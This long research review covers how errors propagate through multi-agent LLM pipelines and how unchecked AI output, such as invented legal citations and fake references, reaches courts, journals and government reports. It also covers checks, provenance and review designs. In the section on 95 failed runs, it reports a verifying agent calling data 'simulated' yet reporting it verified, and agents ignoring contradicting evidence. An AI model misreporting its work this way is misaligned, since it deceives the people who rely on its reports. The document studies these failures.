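Suppose 1,000 errors start as raw facts. The first check catches 754 and lets 246 through. The second catches 127 of these, leaving 119, and the third catches 13. The remaining 106 become invisible, so the chance of an error passing all three checks is 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The researchers attribute the gap to numbers that their program couldn't match after agents had rounded or reformatted them. But the model has a more basic problem, because the three detection rates appear to be shares of all 346 planted errors, not of the errors that had escaped the earlier checks. The first check caught about 261 errors, and all three together caught 266. The later checks mostly flagged the same errors again and caught only about five of the 85 that the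 first one missed, or 6%, whereas the model predicts 57%. This is the failure of independence described above, which is unsurprising given that all three checks run the same code.

The 89.3% escape rate is misleading for the same reason. By the third check, only about a quarter of the planted errors were still in the text, and the check caught roughly 43% of those. The first and second checks caught 78% and 74% of the errors still present when they ran. Errors did become harder to catch once the writer had worked them into prose, but the data don't support the claim that nearly 90% could no longer be caught.

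The researchers recommend checking at the first hand-off if a company can afford only one check. This makes sense, because a raw figure is the easiest thing to compare with a source, but they didn't test a pipeline with only that check. The first check flagged 75% of the errors, but 70% were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst must often have repeated a number that came with a correction. The share fell to 25% in the writer's output. The writer may have acted on the second warning or on the first.

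The checks added only about 0.9 seconds per report and raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. More seriously, in 87 cases the next agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report. Average quality, scored from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, was 3.93 with checks at every hand-off, 4.16 with none and 4.44 with the final check. Since the final check couldn't change the reports, the difference between 4.16 and 4.44 is probably due to chance, and some of the drop to 3.93 may be too. The scores also didn't measure whether the numbers were right.

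These results come from one small financial pipeline with planted errors and a list of correct values to check against. A real company would have to extract the correct values from the filings, and could make mistakes in doing so. The smallest planted errors were fairly large, and the researchers expect their checks to miss errors of under 5% more often.

In a branching workflow, a later hand-off may be a better place for a check than the first. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, plant an error, measure how strongly each agent passes it on, and combine these measurements along every path to predict the error's effect on the final answer. If two agents in a row each pass on half of an error's effect, a quarter remains. But if one agent sends the error to two others that both report to a fourth, the effects along the two paths add up. In tests with three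 Qwen models and six kinds of workflow, the predicted effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model.

The method also identifies the agent whose work deteriorates most after accounting for the effect of earlier agents. When Yu and colleagues gave that agent retrieved documents, final accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16%. The baseline had no retrieval, so the 19 points include the benefit of having any evidence as well as that of giving it to the right agent.

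### When later agents correct the error

Later agents can also make an answer better. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had chains of two or three agents write about topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims and tracked them from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of the claims, made another 19% less wrong, left 21% as uncorrected errors and made 7% worse. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score (0 is best, 1 is worst) fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

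The hallucination score improved, but factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Agents deleted 11% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been correct, so the final answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they contained fewer claims. A single agent with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.35) but the highest accuracy (0.815).

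The improvement also partly reflects which models wrote last. The published averages match only if GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, better than its 0.42 when it went first but worse than Llama 3's 0.27. Going later therefore seems to help, but by less than the main result suggests. Across the six orders, better hallucination scores mostly came with lower factual accuracy. Both are measures of truthfulness, so it is hard to say whether the answers improved.

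Scoring agents' messages with a language model can also penalize an agent for catching a mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which three agents planned trips from partly false information. When an agent reported a teammate's error, the judging model could count the report as a hallucination, which could worsen the agent's score.

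A later agent is more likely to correct an error if it has something to check the claim against. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* saw the original question and every earlier answer, while those in *The Hallucination Snowball* saw only the last agent's text. The *Cascade* agents also wrote about subjects that language models know well, whereas the *Snowball* agents dealt with details that few models could recall, such as a company's exact costs in a given year.

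*MemDoctor* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on an agent's stored memory. Planting wrong values in memory raised the agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points when it had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory, and the agent cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. The experiment covered one model and 20 scenes.

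*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single hand-off in which the receiving agent has enough information to correct the sender. In some cases, the receiving agent cited the correct evidence in its written reasoning but still adopted the sender's wrong conclusion.

### How far errors travelled in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required research. They recorded where each error began, every point at which an agent reused it, and where the failure became visible. The median error, a false belief or faulty plan, had five recorded reuses, with a range of two to eight. The same agent could reuse an error more than once.

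Errors usually began early. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. A check of the final answer would therefore often come long after the original mistake.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to signs of trouble, they usually tried again or made a new plan but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, and no response fully removed the error.

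These figures can't show how often agents fail to correct errors in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. When an agent fixes a mistake, the run is more likely to succeed and so be excluded. The results are therefore compatible with the frequent corrections that Jamshidi and colleagues found. The hop counts also depend on the judgement of a language model, Claude, which annotated the runs. The researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. In 88 runs that people had labelled separately, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human-labelled decisive mistake 59% of the time.

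Some wrong answers came from the software surrounding the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of these the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Agents that check each other's messages would not catch this error, because the faulty answer appears after the last message.

Wang and colleagues also concluded that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have reached the error in 74% of runs, rechecking beliefs against the outside world in 43%, and recording the source of each stored fact in 38%. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have repeated the faulty plan. The researchers didn't rerun any tasks with these safeguards, so they didn't measure how many failures the safeguards would have prevented.

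### When repetition looks like confirmation

When agents read each other's messages, an error can appear to gain support as it spreads. Suppose one agent invents a market figure and two others repeat it. A fourth agent sees three matching answers and may mistake them for three separate findings. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, three agents who looked up the figure independently would all be wrong in one case in 1,000, but if two of them copied the first, all three would be wrong in one case in ten.

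*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models how such a false consensus forms. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the sender is confident, if the claim fits what the agent already believes, and if the sender is influential in the network. The agent then repeats the claim to others, and agreement and confidence can grow from round to round without any new evidence.

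The paper measures how false claims spread using a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. False claims keep spreading if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Six agents answered 1,317 questions over five rounds of discussion. Without a defence, the reproduction number was 1.08. It was highest, at 1.21, in networks where a few agents had many connections, because an error that reaches one of these agents quickly reaches many others.

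Jamshidi then gave less weight to unreliable agents, checked claims against outside evidence, restricted some messages and isolated the worst agents. The reproduction number fell to 0.81, the share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%, and accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.7%. These results are for all four measures combined, and outside evidence could have improved the answers even if the agents had never influenced each other. The questions came from two standard tests, one of them on common misconceptions. Different models are likely to share such errors, so the results may not apply to ordinary work.

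Another remedy, runtime monitoring, compares agents' answers and reasoning before the group settles on an answer. In Sakib and Das (2026), *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, two small models first answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning and could revise its choice.

On cybersecurity questions, the weaker model, Phi-3, corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one correct answer to a wrong one, which raised its accuracy from 60% to 93%. The stronger model, Gemma 2, improved from 88% to 93%. On networking questions, Phi-3 improved from 84% to 92%, but Gemma 2 fell from 91% to 90%. Weaker models have more to gain from another model's reasoning, while a stronger one may abandon correct answers. Sakib and Das used small, older models. The percentages also imply only 58 cybersecurity and 98 networking questions,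 so a few answers could change the smaller differences.

### Fixed rules in ordinary code

A company can also check hand-offs without a language model. Elina's system, Maat, compares each message with a "contract", a list of things the workflow must respect, such as price limits, tax rules and customers' identities. If the contract allows a 10% discount and a pricing agent grants 40%, Maat blocks the message before another agent can issue the invoice. In one insurance test, it stopped a payout of €1,310 that should have been €810. Maat applies each rule the same way every time, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result, but Maat can't catch a false statement that breaks no rule.

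Elina, who works for the company behind Maat, tested it in 522 simulated runs of six workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of the paper reported gains in every workflow. A later audit found that some scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success, even if nothing was wrong. Elina then reviewed all 94 stops by hand. In 58, Maat had caught a real defect, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

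| Workflow | False alarms | Change in score, unexplained stops excluded | Change in score, unexplained stops counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 8 of 20 stops | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 17 of 22 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 3 of 7 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 0 of 5 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 1 of 18 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 6 of 22 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

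The last column shows the results with the rules as they were. In four of the six workflows, the company would have been better off without those rules. The second-to-last column is closer to what correct rules might achieve, but it leaves out many runs, including 16 of 25 in hospital triage. Most false alarms came from a fault that carried settings over from earlier runs and made the checks too strict. Eight occurred because the checks treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. Elina has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet reported new live runs.

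Stopping a workflow early can save money because the remaining agents don't run. With the unexplained stops excluded, the cost of model calls fell by 17–53% in four workflows and hardly changed in the other two. But a false alarm also saves money, by stopping good work, so the saving is only useful if the rules are right. The checks in *The Hallucination Snowball* produced far fewer false alarms, but they only had to compare numbers with known answers, whereas Maat's rules had to allow for every legitimate result.

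### Attaching provenance to claims

Provenance, a record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since, addresses the loss of information at each hand-off. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five agents, each of which had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking dataset and had too little evidence to count as true or false. In one condition, agents received only text. In the other, they also received the claim's source, evidence and history, and a label showing whether it was supported.

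When the same model filled all five positions in the chain, 62.7% of claims kept their original meaning to the end without provenance, compared with 97.0% with it. In a chain of five different models, the figures were 31.3% and 95.7%. Unsupported additions made up 59% of the statements in the mixed chain's final text without provenance, compared with 3% with it.

Agents did not always preserve the provenance record. When the same model ran every stage, 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage had a complete and correct record. If failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of claims would keep a complete record through all five stages. The true share could be higher, because the same claims may have failed repeatedly. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B, the fourth model in line, kept the record intact for only 64.6% of claims, while the other four models kept nearly every record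 intact. The fifth model's 99.9% score measures only how well it preserved the information it received, so it doesn't show that the model repaired Mistral's omissions. A company could avoid much of this problem by using ordinary code to pass the record along instead of having agents copy it.

The format may explain some of the benefit. Agents with provenance had to return the claim in its own labelled field, which could have encouraged them to copy it word for word. Cao and Dou didn't test the same format without the provenance, and they used only small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

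Their experiment also measured whether claims stayed the same, not whether they were true. An unsupported claim that reached the fifth agent unchanged counted as a success, and no agent had to check it or decide whether to use it. Provenance would have made it easier to compare the false Boeing figure with the company's accounts, but someone would still have had to make the comparison.

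## How unchecked AI text reaches courts, journals and the public

In 2022 a court in the US state of Georgia granted Sufyan Esaam a divorce from Nimat Shahid. Esaam had notified her only through a published announcement, which is allowed only after a diligent search for the other person. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case because she believed he hadn't searched properly. The court refused in an order that relied on two earlier decisions that don't exist.

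The trial court's order in *Shahid v. Esaam* cited two cases from a response filed by Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch (Watkins, 2025). The response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The order also "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch. US trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted, so a lawyer's citations can end up in a ruling without the judge ever looking them up.

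Lynch could have looked up the cases before filing the response, and again before drafting the order. Shahid's side could have checked them when they received the response, and the judge could have checked before issuing the order. The opinion gives no sign that anyone looked them up until Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch didn't address this in the appeal brief, which contained 15 citations. Seven were to cases that don't exist, and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees.

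The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow. It made no finding on who had put the invented cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written the brief. It noted that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, a rate it considered consistent with a general-purpose language model. This is weak evidence, because the comparison comes from tests of much older models and the 73% includes the four real cases, which a careless person could have misused without AI.

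The error nearly gained some legal protection because it was in a court order. Esaam's side argued that the appeals court couldn't review the trial court's findings without a transcript of the hearing, which Shahid hadn't supplied. Without one, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. The invented cases were enough to rebut that presumption, but only because Shahid had looked for them.

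### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of similar cases. By his count, it contained 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 10 October it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, typically an invented citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. He also includes some decisions in which someone alleged that AI was involved but nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgement call. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

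Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the 2,184 cases can't be converted into an error rate. The database also leaves out any invented case that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before a judge wrote about it. Its coverage depends partly on people sending in examples, so a country with more volunteers or more searchable court records will appear to have more errors. In June 2026, the database had 1,116 cases from the US, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

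The count also depends on which cases are included. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate UK tracker reached 100 cases in October, but that number includes both suspected and confirmed cases. Some of the difference from Charlotin's 59 must also come from the four months between the two counts.

### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work, after finding seven quotations in his brief that misrepresented earlier rulings or didn't appear in them. According to The Straits Times, the lawyer said that a law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft, which Claude had written. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it.

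Some courts now explicitly require a check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one southern US state's court rules, which requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This makes filers clearly responsible for the check. But a signature, like a click on "approve", is weak evidence that they did it unless somebody looks up some of the cases.

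Answers from specialised legal software also need checking. The same article cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false answers 17–33% of the time, even though they retrieve documents before answering.

There is little evidence on whether sanctions or certification rules have made lawyers check more. The best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, dates from 2023, and Charlotin's database still grew by roughly 140 cases a month between April and October 2026. Sanctions don't seem to have solved the problem, but they may have reduced it. If three times as many filings used AI and the share of those filings citing an invented case fell by half, the number citing one would still rise by 50%. The database may also have grown because courts became better at spotting invented cases or more willing to write about them.

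A better test would be to randomly sample filings from courts that adopted a certification rule at different times and look up every citation, including those no opponent had challenged. If the share of filings that cited invented cases fell soon after each court adopted its rule, the rule probably caused part of the drop.

### Reports for governments

Consultants, unlike lawyers, usually have no opponents who gain from finding their mistakes. In 2025 Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on a system that penalises people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book she had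 never written.

Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee. It disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a generative AI system to help produce the report, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte and the department had both handled the text before Rudge read it, but he had the advantage of knowing his colleague's work.

Invented references are easier to detect than most AI errors, because a reader can look up whether the cited work exists. A reader has to understand both a report and its source to discover that the report's recommendations are based on a misreading. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove.

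### Invented references in research papers

Scientific papers offer a better measure than court cases because researchers can check millions of references whether or not anyone has complained. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked for each title in large bibliographic databases, used a language model to exclude sources that weren't academic works, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

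Because some real works are missing from every database, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of untraceable titles before language models became common and treated only the later increase as AI inventions. By August 2025 that increase had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

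The method can't show which references AI invented, and it works only if nothing else changed. But the increase was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which supports AI as the explanation.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of untraceable references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore likely to miss invented references. If one reference in 50 is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

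Topaz and colleagues reached a much lower estimate in an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. As CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes, their software retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared the titles. It then searched four databases for any title that didn't match. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

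Topaz and colleagues found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies roughly 1,400. The gap probably comes mostly from differences in what each group could detect. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. The team estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were truly invented, but did not estimate how many they missed. Their figure is therefore better read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate depends more on assumptions.

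Neither audit proves that AI caused the increase. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and "paper mills", businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

Estimates for computer science vary for similar reasons. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared titles from eight conferences with several databases, then searched for the missing ones by hand. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counted references that gave the wrong authors for a real work, which a title search can't detect. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences, most of them from 2025.

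For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that didn't seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear.

| Study | What it counted | Publications from 2025 | Result |
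|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Invented titles among references with a PubMed identifier | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% of papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | Invalid references confirmed by hand in the 100 most suspicious publications | Five large publishers | At least 1.6% of publications |
| Xu and colleagues | Untraceable or wrong titles confirmed by hand | Eight AI and security conferences | 1.6% of papers |
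| Sakai and colleagues | Potentially invented references | Three language-processing conferences | 2.6% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | At least two references to non-existent works or with substantially wrong authors | NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences | About 5% of papers |

Automatic screening alone would overstate the number of invented references. In *GhostCite*, only 739 of 2,530 flagged references were invalid, and 136 of those cited real works with wrong details. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, cautious manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. Some of the others may also have been invented, but the researchers couldn't prove it.

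### What moderators and reviewers catch

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The moderators don't set out to check references, and they stop the rest by rejecting poor papers for other reasons. Invented references were about 4.5 times as common in rejected papers as in accepted ones.

The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Peer review seems to remove few of them from papers that journals accept, but this comparison leaves out papers that journals rejected. Some untraceable references may also be real works that no database lists, and an editor has no reason to remove those.

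Screening results suggest that publishers catch more than this. The head of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags roughly ten times as many problem references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. His company sells the tool, and the manuscripts may come from different journals than the papers. But both findings can be true if journals catch most fake references by rejecting whole manuscripts. One political economy journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

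An author's assurance that references were checked is not always reliable either. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the reference. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to find references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified". He said this one was a corrupted citation that had slipped in during drafting, and the journal corrected it. As with the Deloitte report, the error came to light because a reader happened to know the work in question.

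Few other corrections have followed. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Whether later papers copy invented references

An invented reference can spread when other authors copy it from a published paper. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that cited a real paper under the same wrong title. The researchers suspect that the "cite" button on a conference website supplied the faulty reference. The case shows that authors copy references without checking them, but it doesn't show that they copy references invented by AI.

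Researchers cited non-existent papers long before chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes a non-existent article about scientific writing that had almost 400 citations. It started as an example in a publisher's formatting instructions, and many authors apparently left it in their papers by mistake. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025) discusses another non-existent paper, with 43 citations in Google Scholar, and warns against blaming language models for all such cases.

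The evidence that authors copy AI-invented references from other papers is weaker. Topaz said in a statement quoted by HealthDay that other papers already cite some of the invented references his team had identified, but he gave no number. Zhao and colleagues found a growing share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Some authors may have copied these from each other, while others may have got the same invented reference from the same language model, since models often repeat their mistakes. Counting these references doesn't show how many arose each way.

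Repeated citation makes an invented title harder to detect. A researcher who searches Google Scholar for the title may find an entry with several citations and conclude that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title as real if several papers consistently cite it, so their estimate leaves out some of the most widely cited invented titles.

### When people assume that someone else has checked

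Recipients often can't tell whether anyone checked a text, so they judge it partly by who sent it. This is reasonable if the sender usually checks. It fails when the sender also trusted the text because of who it came from, since each new name makes the text look more reliable without making it more accurate.

The survey in *GhostCite* suggests how unchecked references reach journals. Of 94 researchers, 91.5% said authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, yet 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% didn't check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected that one was invented. Thirty reviewers are too few for precise figures, but authors and reviewers both seem to leave some of the checking to others.

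Zhao and colleagues found far fewer invented references in papers by larger teams, which may suggest that co-authors don't mostly rely on each other to check. But larger teams may also include more experienced researchers, who are more likely to recognise that a paper in their field doesn't exist.

Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that in about 75% of shares, the person hadn't clicked on the link. Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere, and few of the articles can have been AI-generated. The figure is also a poor estimate for work documents, where the sender may have to answer for a mistake. But it shows that a share is very weak evidence that the sender read the text, let alone checked it.

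### A model of forwarding with costly checks

Economists have studied when people will take the trouble to check a message before passing it on. In Papanastasiou's *Fake News Propagation and Detection* (2020), people see an article in turn, and each decides whether to inspect it and whether to share it. False articles can spread widely even though everyone wants to share only true ones.

Suppose a person receives a message and thinks it has probability *π* of being wrong. Passing on a correct message adds *b* to their payoff, and passing on a wrong one subtracts *ℓ*. Inspecting the message subtracts *c* and always reveals whether it is right. The person has three choices.

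| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pass it on without inspecting | (1 − *π*)*b* − *πℓ* |
| Inspect, and pass it on only if it is right | (1 − *π*)*b* − *c* |
| Discard it | 0 |

As with a single user, inspecting the message is better than passing it on uninspected only when *π* is above *c*/*ℓ*. If the message is very likely to be wrong, discarding it can be better still.

Suppose *b* is $50 and *ℓ* is $100. Half of the people can inspect a message for $5, so they do it when the chance of an error is above 5%. The other half must spend $20, so they inspect only when the chance is above 20%. Everyone knows these numbers, but nobody can see whether the sender inspected the message. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 start out wrong.

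| Recipient | Chance that the message is wrong on arrival | Who inspects | Wrong messages passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | People with low costs | 50 |
| Second | 5.3% | People with low costs | 25 |
| Third and later | 2.7% | Nobody | 25 |

The first two recipients remove 75 of the 100 wrong messages. The remaining messages are then reliable enough that neither the third recipient nor anyone later has a reason to inspect them, so the other 25 wrong messages can be passed on indefinitely. If recipients who can inspect messages easily had kept doing so, only about three wrong messages would have got past the fifth recipient.

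If the second recipient wrongly believes that every sender inspects, checking stops one step earlier and 50 wrong messages remain in circulation instead of 25. AI could lead recipients to make this mistake if they still assume that a colleague's report took as much care as writing it by hand would have.

The number of wrong copies also depends on how many people each recipient can reach. If the third recipient forwards each message to 40 people, the 25 wrong messages become 1,000 wrong copies. The sender's own loss may be no larger, in which case they still have no reason to pay $5.

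Who receives a message also affects whether the sender checks it. In *Misinformation: Strategic Sharing, Homophily, and Endogenous Echo Chambers* (2021), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius model people who gain when others share their articles but fear that someone will expose a false one. Senders have more reason to check an article when people with different beliefs are likely to see it, and false articles then often die out quickly, but they check less and false articles spread further when they expect only like-minded readers. Employees who all welcome the same optimistic market figure could likewise check it less, so their company might do better to send it to a sceptical department first.

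*Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, 2023) models the spread of a true message and a false one, the rumour. People who hear either may believe it, disbelieve it or make the effort to verify it. Those who verify can then spread the truth, whereas in the example above they only stop the error. But whenever the truth survives in the long run, so does the rumour. More communication by itself doesn't change how common the rumour is relative to the truth. Contact mainly among like-minded people can help or harm, depending on how verification works and how much people verify.

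The second model fits disputed public claims, such as a false statistic in the news, better than a market figure in an internal report, where there may be no competing message. Economists did not design these models of sharing and rumours for AI text. The models mostly deal with articles whose claims divide people, but an invented court case or reference may offend nobody and so give nobody a reason to look it up.

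## Which product designs get people to check

In the forwarding example, half of the recipients had to spend $20 to inspect a message. If a product let everyone do it for $5, the first recipient would inspect every message and forward none of the 100 wrong ones. Besides making checks cheaper, designers can point people to the doubtful parts of an output, make them pause before they accept it, or have a machine do the checking.

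A fair test of a design has to count the errors people catch, the correct outputs they reject, and the time they spend. If it counts only the errors, distrust can look like better checking. For example, if a warning led people to reject a third of all outputs at random, they would reject a third of the wrong ones without having looked at any. Few of the experiments below measure all three, and most don't record whether people checked.

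### Excerpts, whole documents and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

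| Supporting information | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three excerpts | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people who read the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others. They accepted nearly every answer, which works well when most answers are right. They also trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

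The experiment probably makes AI explanations look worse than they have to be. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to the answer anyway. An explanation that gave arguments for and against the answer might mislead fewer people.

People who saw the excerpts rejected correct answers more often, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. For simple facts, such as a location, the kind of supporting information didn't clearly affect accuracy.

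None of this shows which design gets more people to check, because the results describe only people who had already decided to look. The researchers excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting information or had opened it for too few answers.

### Comparing two designs by errors and minutes

Suppose AI extracts 1,000 facts for a firm and gets 100 wrong, and the firm's staff judge every one. They spend five minutes looking up each fact they reject and always find the correct answer. The table applies the rates from the experiment to this case.

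| Design | Wrong answers left | Minutes judging | Minutes looking up | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three excerpts | 19 (1.9%) | 550 | 1,125 | 1,675 |
| AI explanation | 60 (6.0%) | 423 | 290 | 713 |

With the excerpts, people catch 41 more errors but spend 962 more minutes, or about 23 minutes for each extra error. At $30 an hour, that is about $12, so the excerpts are the better choice if a typical uncaught error costs the firm more than that. People spend most of the extra time looking up answers that were already right. Showing the whole article would leave 26 errors and take about 1,540 minutes. This is less time than with the excerpts, because people would save more time on needless lookups than they would lose by reading more slowly.

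If staff used the excerpts on only half the answers, about 60 errors would remain, the same number as if they read an AI explanation for every answer. They would spend about 840 minutes with the excerpts, compared with 713 with the explanations. A quick design that people use every time may therefore be no safer than a slower one they use half the time.

These figures assume that staff would catch the same share of errors when 10% of the answers are wrong as when 30% are. They would probably catch a smaller share at 10%, because people tend to be worse at spotting errors when errors are rare.

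### Whether a justification helps

Chatbots often justify their answers without being asked, and a good justification should make a wrong answer easier to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this error verifiability. To measure it, they sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without a justification. They then find the share of each group that readers judge correctly with the justification, and average the four shares.

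The measure gives equal weight to the answers the model got right and the answers it got wrong, so a reader can't score well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but scores only 0.5, the same as someone who guesses.

In one test, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when the answers came without a justification and 80.9% when they came with one. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

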